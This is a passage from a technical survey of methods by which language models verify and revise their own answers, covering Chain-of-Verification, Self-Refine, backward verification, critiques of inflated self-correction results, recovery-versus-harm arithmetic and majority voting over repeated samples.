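Factor-and-revise requires extra computation. It needs up to 1 + *s* + 2*f* prompts for a text with *s* sentences and *f* facts, so a five-sentence biography with 16 facts takes up to 38 prompts instead of one. The system can run many of them at the same time.

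### Tests on newer models

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) applied factor-and-revise to Llama 3.1 on four sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. It scored the answers with a version of F1 that penalizes stating too few supported facts. On the 70B model, F1 fell by 0.5 to 2.5 points on three sets and rose by 0.6 on biographies. On the 8B model, it fell on all four, by 4 to 19 points. Precision was high, but the revised answers were often shorter, and a GPT-4o judge usually preferred the unrevised 70B answers. These results contradict the 2023 results less than they seem to, because FActScore does not count missing facts as errors.

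*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for Chain-of-Verification, averaged over several models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study used about 100 questions per benchmark. The method raised scores by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, and by 4 to 10 points on three sets of mathematics problems, but lowered them by 1.4 points on a test of common sense. On GPQA's very hard science questions, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 37.4%.

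That last gain may come partly from fixing unusable or unscored answers rather than correcting mistaken claims. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a baseline below that suggests that the scoring missed some answers or that the models failed to give usable ones. Self-Refine, which has the model criticise its draft with the draft in view, gained 22 points on the same questions and did better than Chain-of-Verification on four of the six benchmarks where both ran, so hiding the draft can't explain most of these gains. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most tasks under the four self-correction methods that use no outside tools.

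The most direct recent test of hiding the draft is in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026). It covered eight open models, from 3 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When the models answered verification questions without the response in view, they caught 59% of wrong responses, up from 55%, and left the same share of right responses alone. The full Chain-of-Verification method barely improved the accuracy of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, even with up to ten rounds of correction.

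These results concern reasoning, which the original method was not designed for. A model can recall a birthplace as a separate fact, but a step in a proof often makes sense only with the steps before it. Samanta and colleagues did better by having the model find its first wrong step and start again from there. For long factual answers, the evidence on newer models is thinner and less favourable than the original paper would suggest.

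### Is a short question easier than a long answer?

Chain-of-Verification depends on the model answering a short, direct question more accurately than it states the same fact in a long draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues report that only about 17% of the entries in Llama's lists were right, but that the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual entries. The two tasks differ, though, because listing means naming people linked to a given city, while checking means naming the city linked to a given person. The results show that checking was easier than listing, which is enough for the method to work on lists, but they don't show that the model answers the same question better when asked it alone.

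In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) put 3,000 questions on 600 topics from Wikipedia to 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each question on its own, then combined the five questions on each topic into a single query. Every model answered more accurately when the questions were asked separately, except the two smallest, which did badly both ways.

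Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact requested to 30% on the fifth. After three wrong answers in a row, the next answer was right 24% of the time, compared with a baseline of 45%. Errors may well lead to further errors, but some of this pattern would appear anyway, because half the topics were obscure and a run of mistakes is partly a sign that the model knows little about the topic.

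The short form corrects fewer errors than these figures might suggest. For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts were either right in both forms or wrong in both, and wrong in both was more common. For example, if 25% of facts are right in both forms and 50% are wrong in both, the remaining 25% are right in only one. A check can replace a false claim with the truth only in that last group. It might still flag some of the facts that are wrong in both, since Obaid ul Islam and colleagues counted two wrong answers as a match even if they differed.

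A model's ability to check a fact also depends on how often the fact appeared in training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it, and with enough training the gap usually closed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 followed the same pattern on real facts. Checking helped little with winning lottery numbers, which the models had barely learned, or with recent share prices, which they could already produce. It helped most with facts they had partly learned, such as basketball scores from around 2013. For these, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. More reasoning did not close the gap between producing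 and checking answers.

This seems to favour yes/no questions, which did worse in Chain-of-Verification. The results probably differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, whereas a model checking its own draft has to reject errors that were plausible enough for it to generate. The 88% rejection rate therefore probably overstates how many of its own errors a model would catch. Open questions would also expose outdated claims that yes/no questions would let through. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer but still said yes to both the new and the old.

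### Claims that no question covers

If the planned questions miss a false claim, nothing contradicts it and it normally passes into the revised answer. For one claim, the chance of a correction is roughly

P(a question covers it) × P(the answer contradicts it) × P(the revision acts on the conflict).

If the chances were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the method would fix only half of the false claims. In the example about the Mexican–American War, the user asked for its primary cause. The three verification questions shown are all about dates, so none tests whether the draft names the right cause.

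An open question can also repeat a false premise from the draft. If the draft invents a politician and the question is "Where was she born?", the model may supply a birthplace instead of stating that she doesn't exist. The user may then trust the response more because it has been checked.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

Factored Verification makes gaps less likely by checking each claim in turn, without first choosing what to ask. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, developed it at Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, for summaries of academic papers. A model splits the summary into claims and judges each one against the source text. The estimated chance that the whole summary is right is the product of the chances for its claims:

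P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim *n*).

If each of ten claims has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60%. This calculation multiplies the individual probabilities, which assumes that errors are independent. The method flags a summary if the product falls below a threshold.

When a model checks a summary against its source text instead of relying on what it learned in training, factual errors from training do less damage. The important step is to check each claim separately from the others. When ChatGPT listed and checked all the claims in a single prompt, it correctly classified 63.3% of the summaries in the HaluEval benchmark as sound or hallucinated. With separate prompts, it reached 71.2%. GPT-4 gained much less, reaching 76.2% compared with 75.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

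George and Stuhlmüller then had models revise summaries of eight abstracts using the critiques of their unsupported claims. Reported hallucinations per summary fell from 1.26 to 0.69 for GPT-4 and from 2.32 to 1.43 for Claude 2. Asking GPT-4 in general terms to find and fix its false claims raised the count. The same kind of check both guided the revisions and measured the results, so the measured improvement may be too large. The researchers also checked about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. About a third of the "unsupported" verdicts could therefore have led a model to change a sound sentence.

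### Working backwards from an answer

In a reasoning problem, a model can check an answer by using it to recover part of the question. The method in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) first samples several candidate answers. Suppose Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. The candidates are 18 and 2. The model rewrites each candidate as a statement, and the system hides one of the original numbers. For the candidate 2, this gives: "Jackie has X apples. Adam has 8. Jackie has 2 more than Adam. What is X?" The answer is 10, which matches the hidden number. For the candidate 18, X would be 26, which does not match.

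The system hides each number in turn and repeats the test several times. The score of a candidate *y* is

Score(*y*) = Σₚ Σᵣ **1**[*x*ₚᵣ(*y*) = *f*ᵣ],

where *f*ᵣ is the hidden number and *x*ₚᵣ(*y*) is the model's value for it on attempt *p*. The candidate with the most matches wins. Hiding only one number at random could fail, because some numbers have no bearing on the answer. For instance, nobody can work out how long Dana worked on Friday from what she earned at the weekend. For problems without suitable numbers, the model judges instead whether the conditions and the answer fit together.

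This is another way to separate the check from the draft. The model receives the proposed answer but not the reasoning behind it, and it can't copy the old solution because it has to solve for a different unknown.

With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60.8% to 65.1%. But it selected from five candidate answers, while the baseline had only one. When Weng and colleagues took the two leading candidates from a self-consistency vote and used the backward check to choose between them, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%, and the gain was no more than 0.4 points on any of the eight benchmarks.

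The check can also find the right answer only if it is among the candidates. If every candidate is wrong, the check can only pick the one that fits best. On GSM8K problems with one right candidate and one to four wrong ones, it picked the right one 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice. A wrong answer can also pass if the model makes the same mistake in both steps. A model that takes "how many more" to mean "how many altogether" will answer 18, and if it reads the rewritten problem the same way, it will subtract 8 from 18 and recover Jackie's 10 apples.

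## Does asking a model to reconsider improve its answer?

Asking a model to reconsider raises its accuracy only if more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. This tends to happen when the model can check an answer against the question, as with a logic puzzle, or when many of its first answers were wrong. A strong model answering from memory gains little and can become less accurate, because most of its first answers were already right.

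### Draft, critique and revise

Chain-of-Verification has a model answer specific questions about its draft. A simpler loop asks only for a critique. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave this loop its best-known form, which uses one model *M* throughout. For a question *x*, the steps are:

*y*₀ = *M*(*x*)

*f*ₜ = *M*(*x*, *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

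Here *y*₀ is the first draft and *f*ₜ is the model's feedback on draft *t*. The model writes each new draft given all the earlier drafts and feedback. Every step has its own prompt with worked examples, and the feedback examples include both a fault and a remedy. For example, the feedback on code that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop is to use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 instead. The process ends when the feedback contains no further changes or after four rounds.

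GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained about 20 points on average across seven tasks when they revised their own answers. Most of the tasks had no single right answer. In the dialogue task, GPT-4 judged its own replies and preferred the revised version to the first draft 75% of the time. On school mathematics problems, which do have a right answer, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of these problems was that everything looked good. The gains rose to 5 points or more when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, so the main obstacle was noticing the errors.

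### How early tests overstated the gains

Other researchers had reported large gains on reasoning questions, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found out why. In those experiments, the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the two matched. Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds with the key and then without it. Accuracy is in per cent:

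| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

When the answer key is used to decide which answers to revise, right answers are left unchanged and wrong ones get more tries. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, replacing each wrong answer with a different option at random, then doing the same for those still wrong, would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 86%. Random guessing could therefore account for most of the apparent self-correction on that benchmark.

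Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell sharply. The wrong options on that test are often related to the question, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to find problems pushed it towards one of them. More neutral requests lowered scores less. GPT-4 Turbo's score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to between 90% and 91% after two rounds, depending on the wording. The tests of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo used at most 200 questions per benchmark, so drops of a point or two could be chance. Llama 2 70B's fall from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K is too large to be chance.

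Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to critique its answer adds no new information but still changes the input, so it can lead the model away from its best answer. On this view, asking a model to reconsider is another change of prompt, which would flip unstable answers from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. A model that is usually right has more right answers than wrong ones to flip.

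Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt had inflated one of the Self-Refine results. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones, and revision raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the first draft covered 82%, and revision lowered this to 75%.

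Two rounds of revision take five calls to the model instead of one, so revision should also be compared with other methods that use the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues did not make this comparison for simple revision, but they did for debate, a related method in which copies of ChatGPT criticise one another's solutions. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

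*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this criticism to the whole field. It calls a test unrealistic if it relies on information a real user would not have, such as the answer key, and unfair if the first draft was worse than it needed to be. For example, it is unfair to let a system search the web only while revising, because it could have searched before drafting. Letting a system run its code only at the revision stage is fair, because the code has to be written before it can be run.

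After setting aside the flawed tests, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Revision worked with reliable external feedback, after training on large amounts of correction data, and on tasks unusually suited to it, such as writing lists, whose entries a model can check one at a time. They considered the bottleneck to be producing feedback rather than acting on it. Their survey covers work up to May 2024, so it offers little evidence about the reasoning models that followed.

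### Repairs and losses

A short calculation explains how the same revision procedure can help one model and hurt another. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. The recovery rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and the harm rate *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. Out of *N* questions, the model repairs (1 − *a*)*rN* answers and spoils *ahN*. Replacing one wrong answer with another has no effect on accuracy, so

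change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

If revision corrects 35% of a model's wrong answers (the recovery rate, *r*) and spoils 5% of its right ones (the harm rate, *h*), a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 17.5 points and loses 2.5, for a net gain of 15. A model that starts at 90% gains 3.5 points and loses 4.5, for a net loss of 1. The gains and losses cancel when the starting accuracy is *r*/(*r* + *h*), which here is 87.5%. For a model that is already right 97% of the time, revision improves accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than 32 times the harm rate. A procedure that helped an older model can therefore hurt a more accurate successor, even if the successor is equally good at revising.

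Under the formula, accuracy would move towards *r*/(*r* + *h*) over repeated rounds if both rates stayed the same. An accuracy of 50% would rise to 65%, 74% and then 79%, while one of 90% would fall to 89% and then 88.4%. In practice the rates change between rounds, because the model repairs the easiest errors first.

### Twenty-nine open models

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tracked how often revision corrected wrong answers and how often it spoiled correct ones in 29 open models on three tasks. BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a passage, GSM8K tests arithmetic, and Corr2Cause asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Each model answered a question, then received its answer back with an instruction to reconsider. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

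Zhang gives detailed counts for six cases. The break-even column applies the formula *r*/(*r* + *h*) to them:

| Model and task | First accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
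| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 89% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but still gained 25.5 points because it started with only 230 right answers. The larger model started with 2,921 right answers and changed 159 of them to wrong ones while correcting 122 errors, so it ended with fewer right answers than it started with.

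Some of the largest gains may have come from letting the model finish a solution that was cut off, rather than from correcting errors. On GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B scored 21% on its first answers and Qwen2.5 72B scored 41%, while the much older GPT-3.5 scored 76% in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Zhang recovered the settings of one GSM8K run, which allowed only 256 tokens per response. If other runs had similar limits, their first answers may have been incomplete, and so examples of the weak first drafts that Kamoi and colleagues warn about.

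On Corr2Cause, three models started at exactly 84.77%, which suggests that all three gave one answer to every question and that this answer is right 84.77% of the time. A model could then gain just by giving that answer more often. Qwen3-Coder 30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, close to that figure. Some losses look equally odd, such as Devstral 2 (123 billion parameters) falling from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ's yes/no questions. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model either reversed most of its answers or gave many that the software could not read and marked as wrong.

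The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang held the first answers of 11 models on BoolQ fixed and tried five instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging a change. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and more forceful requests to switch led to additional changes, more of which introduced errors than corrected them.

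### Deciding when to revise

A system could avoid some of the harm by revising only selected answers. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to choose them using only features of the first answer, such as its probability and format. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. Elsewhere the gates helped little or did harm. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K when it revised every answer, and the gate added only 0.6 more. For Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, revising every answer gained 27.6 points, and using the gate eliminated the whole gain.

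Zhang also had a selector choose one policy for each model and task: never revise, always revise or use the gate. Accuracy was still lower than that of the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. Both the gate and the selector must learn from questions with known answers, which a user may not have for a new task.

Zhang warns that the records behind these results are incomplete. Question-by-question files confirm the scores before and after revision in only two cases, both on GSM8K. Zhang could not match every gate result to a saved configuration or confirm that the questions used to build the gates were separate from those used to test them. The gate results are therefore exploratory. The counts of models that gained or lost accuracy don't depend on the gates, but they come from the same partly documented runs.

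### Why answers that are easy to check benefit most

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results, on tasks chosen because revision seemed likely to work. The study tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro (version 3 or 2.5, depending on the task), all at temperature zero. The tests were logical satisfiability problems, two sets of reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. Revision raised the score in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and test, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant.

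Satisfiability showed the largest gains. The task is to make every clause of a formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Consider three clauses:

- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C

Suppose the draft answer sets all three variables to true. Substituting these values shows that the third clause fails, and changing B to false satisfies it and keeps the others satisfied. With 20 variables there are more than a million settings, but checking one of them still takes a single pass through the clauses. The question contains everything needed to test the answer, so the model can find an error without knowing the solution.

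Stav and colleagues report that revision removed an average of 66% of the errors on these problems. Their counts also give the recovery and harm rates, which look very different on Humanity's Last Exam:

| Model | Satisfiability, before and after | Recovery | Harm | Humanity's Last Exam, before and after | Recovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
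| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | under 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | under 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

All five models improved on both tests, but for a different reason on each. On satisfiability, they corrected at least half of their wrong answers and spoiled almost none of their right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, four of the five spoiled more than half of their right answers and improved only because they had so few to lose. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second attempt can easily get wrong. Spoiling right answers at those rates would sharply lower the accuracy of a model that was usually right.

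Gemini Pro, the strongest model, gained the least on most of the question sets. On satisfiability, it could improve by at most 3 points. Stav and colleagues also suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning towards its first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, it had many errors to correct, but its two rates imply a break-even point of about 37%, just above its starting score.

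Some of the gain on satisfiability may come from better instructions in the revision prompt. The first prompt is only a request for a setting that makes every clause true, while the revision prompt also includes instructions for testing the clauses one by one. Huang and colleagues raised the same objection to Self-Refine. Stav and colleagues left comparisons with repeated sampling for future work, so their results don't show that revision is the best use of the extra computation.

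To test the role of checking more broadly, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 kinds of puzzle for how easy the answers are to verify and how much reasoning they require. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning required. Revision raised accuracy by 16 points on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, but lowered it by 4 points on film recommendations, which were rated low on both measures. Ease of verification predicts the gain only loosely, since bracket-matching puzzles were rated the easiest to verify but gained only 3 points.

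Revision did the most harm where a model changed almost every answer. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### Facts recalled from memory

When a question asks for a remembered fact, it contains no conditions that the model can check its answer against. If a model has answered that the Tarn Head lighthouse opened in 1887, nothing in the question shows whether that date is right. The model can only judge the date using what it learned in training, which is also where the date came from.

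Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured how many of its own errors a model can correct. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was right and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model used greedy decoding, so the improvement did not come from random sampling.

The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It then changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected and about a quarter of those it had accepted. In total it changed roughly half of its wrong answers, but about a third of these changes produced the right answer, so it corrected only about 16% of its errors. Accuracy still rose because the model almost never changed a right answer. Reconsidering was therefore much safer here than on Humanity's Last Exam.

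### Why models miss their own errors

Part of the reason is that a model's mistakes look plausible to the model. Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma judge false answers that it had not written. On a scale where 0 means no ability to tell correct answers from false ones, it scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when those false answers were hard to spot and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question.

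The model's verdict also seems to be largely settled before it is asked to verify its answer. Kumaran and colleagues examined the hidden state at the line break just after the answer, where the model has processed the question and the answer but not the instruction to verify. They tried to predict which wrong answers the model would accept. The probability of the answer's tokens predicted this no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while the model's stated confidence reached 0.74 and a simple classifier using the hidden state reached 0.96.

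Scrambling the model's internal representation of the answer almost eliminated its ability to judge that answer. Restoring only the hidden state at the line break, in a middle layer, brought back about 74% of that ability, which shows that the signal there can causally influence the verdict. Erasing only that hidden state had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same information.

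Reading this signal more accurately would not by itself make the answers right, because the 0.96 measures how well the hidden state predicts the model's verdict, and that verdict is wrong for most errors. Kumaran and colleagues emphasise that the hidden state also predicts which changed answers will be right, which the model's outward behaviour did not reveal. But the AUROC for this prediction was only 0.61 on Gemma's own trivia answers, compared with 0.77 for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

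Whether a model objects to a claim can also depend on whether the chat software labels the claim as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its work. They then repeated the identical claim labeled as a user's message, a tool's output or a note in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type, at least one of these labels significantly raised the share of trials in which the model explicitly rejected the claim. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

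Repetition alone does not explain the effect. On arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5 72B rejected the false claim in 17% of trials. It did so in 23% of trials when Chen and colleagues repeated the claim within the model's own reasoning, and in 70% when they presented it as a note in memory. Three prompts that encouraged the model to distrust its own reasoning also produced rejection rates far below 70%.

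But no label significantly changed how often the models reached the right answer in the arithmetic trials, although with 30 problems per test the study could have missed a moderate effect. Without relabelling, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B were right in 77% and 70% of these trials, usually because they recalculated without mentioning the false step. Relabelling therefore looks more useful for flagging an error than for correcting one. The researchers also planted the errors themselves and kept only problems on which the model had not flagged the error without an audit instruction. A model that produces a false date from its own training may not flag it under any label.

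In longer reasoning, a model also has to find where it went wrong. Samanta and colleagues had models reason in numbered steps, writing one complete step at a time. When the final answer was wrong, they told the model so, asked it to name the first bad step and had it continue from the step before. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of these attempts went back far enough to remove the first error, compared with 17% to 67% when the model had to quote the faulty passage from unnumbered reasoning. These shares are estimates, because three Claude models were used to locate the first error. Going back far enough made a successful repair 2.7 times as likely, because an error left in place tends to mislead the rest of the solution.

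When the answer key was used to identify wrong solutions, the method improved results by 15% to 31%. Without it, the models had to judge their own work, and they wrongly flagged about a quarter of the correct solutions they checked. This error rate rose over repeated rounds, partly because solutions that the model recognised as correct left the loop early. Overall, the models corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong responses and spoiled 3.9% of the initially correct ones. At those rates, revision would help a model that starts below about 73% accuracy and hurt one that starts above it.

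## When does a vote over repeated answers find the right one?

A vote over repeated answers finds the right one when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. The right answer can win with less than half the vote if the wrong votes are split among different answers. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that answer.

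### Sampling many solutions and counting the answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this vote as a replacement for greedy decoding on reasoning problems. Self-consistency has four steps:

1. Give the model the question, with a few worked examples that reason step by step before answering.
2. Sample *n* responses at a temperature above zero.
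3. Extract the final answer from each response, such as the number after "The answer is", and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the most common answer.

If *a*ᵢ is the answer in response *i*, the method returns the answer *a* with the highest count Σᵢ **1**[*a*ᵢ = *a*].

A vote that counts only final answers lets different solutions support the same answer. Suppose a model's most probable solution has a probability of 0.3 and ends in 26, while every other solution has a probability of 0.2 or less and ends in 18. Choosing the most probable solution gives 26, as greedy decoding can, even though about 70% of samples will end in 18.

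Wang and colleagues compared one greedy answer with a vote over 40 samples. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | CommonSenseQA, greedy | CommonSenseQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 57.9 | 63.1 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 81.5 |

These results are for models from 2022. The method became famous for gains of 18 points on school mathematics, but its gains on common-sense questions were much smaller. LaMDA improved on GSM8K even though most of its answers there were wrong. Arithmetic slips tend to produce many different wrong numbers, so the right answer can be the most common one even when it appears in fewer than half of the attempts.

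Voting over repeated answers requires answers that software can match, such as numbers, multiple-choice options or short names. For longer text, it would first require a way to decide whether two responses agree.

### More samples of one question

When a model answers the same prompt repeatedly, its answers are independent draws from one distribution. As the number of answers grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct.

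Consider two invented questions that a model answers correctly 40% of the time. On question A, the other 60% is split evenly among three wrong answers. On question B, one wrong answer has 45% and another has 15%. The chance that the vote is right is approximately:

| Samples | Question A: right 40%, wrong 20%, 20%, 20% | Question B: right 40%, wrong 45%, 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 40 | 90% | 37% |
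| 100 | 99% | 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4% |

Accuracy on a single try cannot distinguish these questions, and yet voting nearly always succeeds on one and eventually fails on the other. The failure is slow because the wrong answer leads by only 5 points. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a bound that shows how the lead matters. If there are *M* possible answers and the right one leads every rival by at least *θ*, the vote fails with a probability of at most

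(*M* − 1) × e^(−*nθ*²/2).

The number of samples *n* appears only in the product *nθ*², so halving the lead *θ* requires four times as many samples for the same guarantee.

Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, describe the same result with a quantity they call deceptiveness. It compares the probability of the right answer, P(*C*), with that of the most common wrong one, P(*I*):

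*δ* = P(*I*) / (P(*C*) + P(*I*)).

They prove that, as the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches 1 if *δ* is below 0.5 and 0 if it is above. Here *δ* is 0.33 for question A and 0.53 for question B. The other wrong answers affect only how quickly accuracy approaches that limit.

Voting removes unstable errors when the right answer is the most common one, but otherwise it can make them look persistent. On question B, a single sample is right four times in ten, but repeated votes of 1,000 samples each will give the same wrong answer almost every time.

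### Condorcet's theorem and correlated votes

The Marquis de Condorcet made a case for majority voting in 1785 with his jury theorem, which concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter is right with the same probability *p* > 1/2, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101. If *p* is below 1/2, the probability that the majority is right approaches 0 instead.

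Independence is the hard assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters can be correlated without influencing one another. Jurors who vote in secret and never talk have still heard the same witnesses, so a convincing liar may mislead all of them.

The cost of correlation can be expressed as an effective number of voters. Give each vote the value 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *r* be the correlation between any two votes. The share of right votes then has a variance of

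*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

With *m* independent voters, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Twenty votes with a correlation *r* of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3 independent votes (20/6.7). Adding more votes never raises this effective number above 1/*r*, which here is about 3.3.

This may seem to contradict the independence of samples, but the two statements concern different things. For a fixed question, the first sample tells us nothing about the second beyond what the model's distribution already tells us. Across a test, some questions are easy for the model and others are hard. If we don't know which kind we have, a wrong first answer suggests a hard question and so makes a wrong second answer more likely. The correlation is

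*r* = (variance of the model's accuracy between questions) / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is now its average accuracy.

Suppose a test has only yes/no questions, and a model is right 90% of the time on each question in one half and 30% of the time on each question in the other. Its average accuracy is 60%, the variance between questions is 0.09 and *r* is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. A large vote will be right on the first half and wrong on the second, so it will score 50%, which is worse than the 60% expected from a single sample. Condorcet's formula, applied to the average accuracy, predicts a score of 100%.

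Aksu proves the general version for two-way choices. As the number of voters grows, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding votes cannot eliminate those errors. If there are no such cases, correlation between voters slows convergence on the right answer but does not prevent it.

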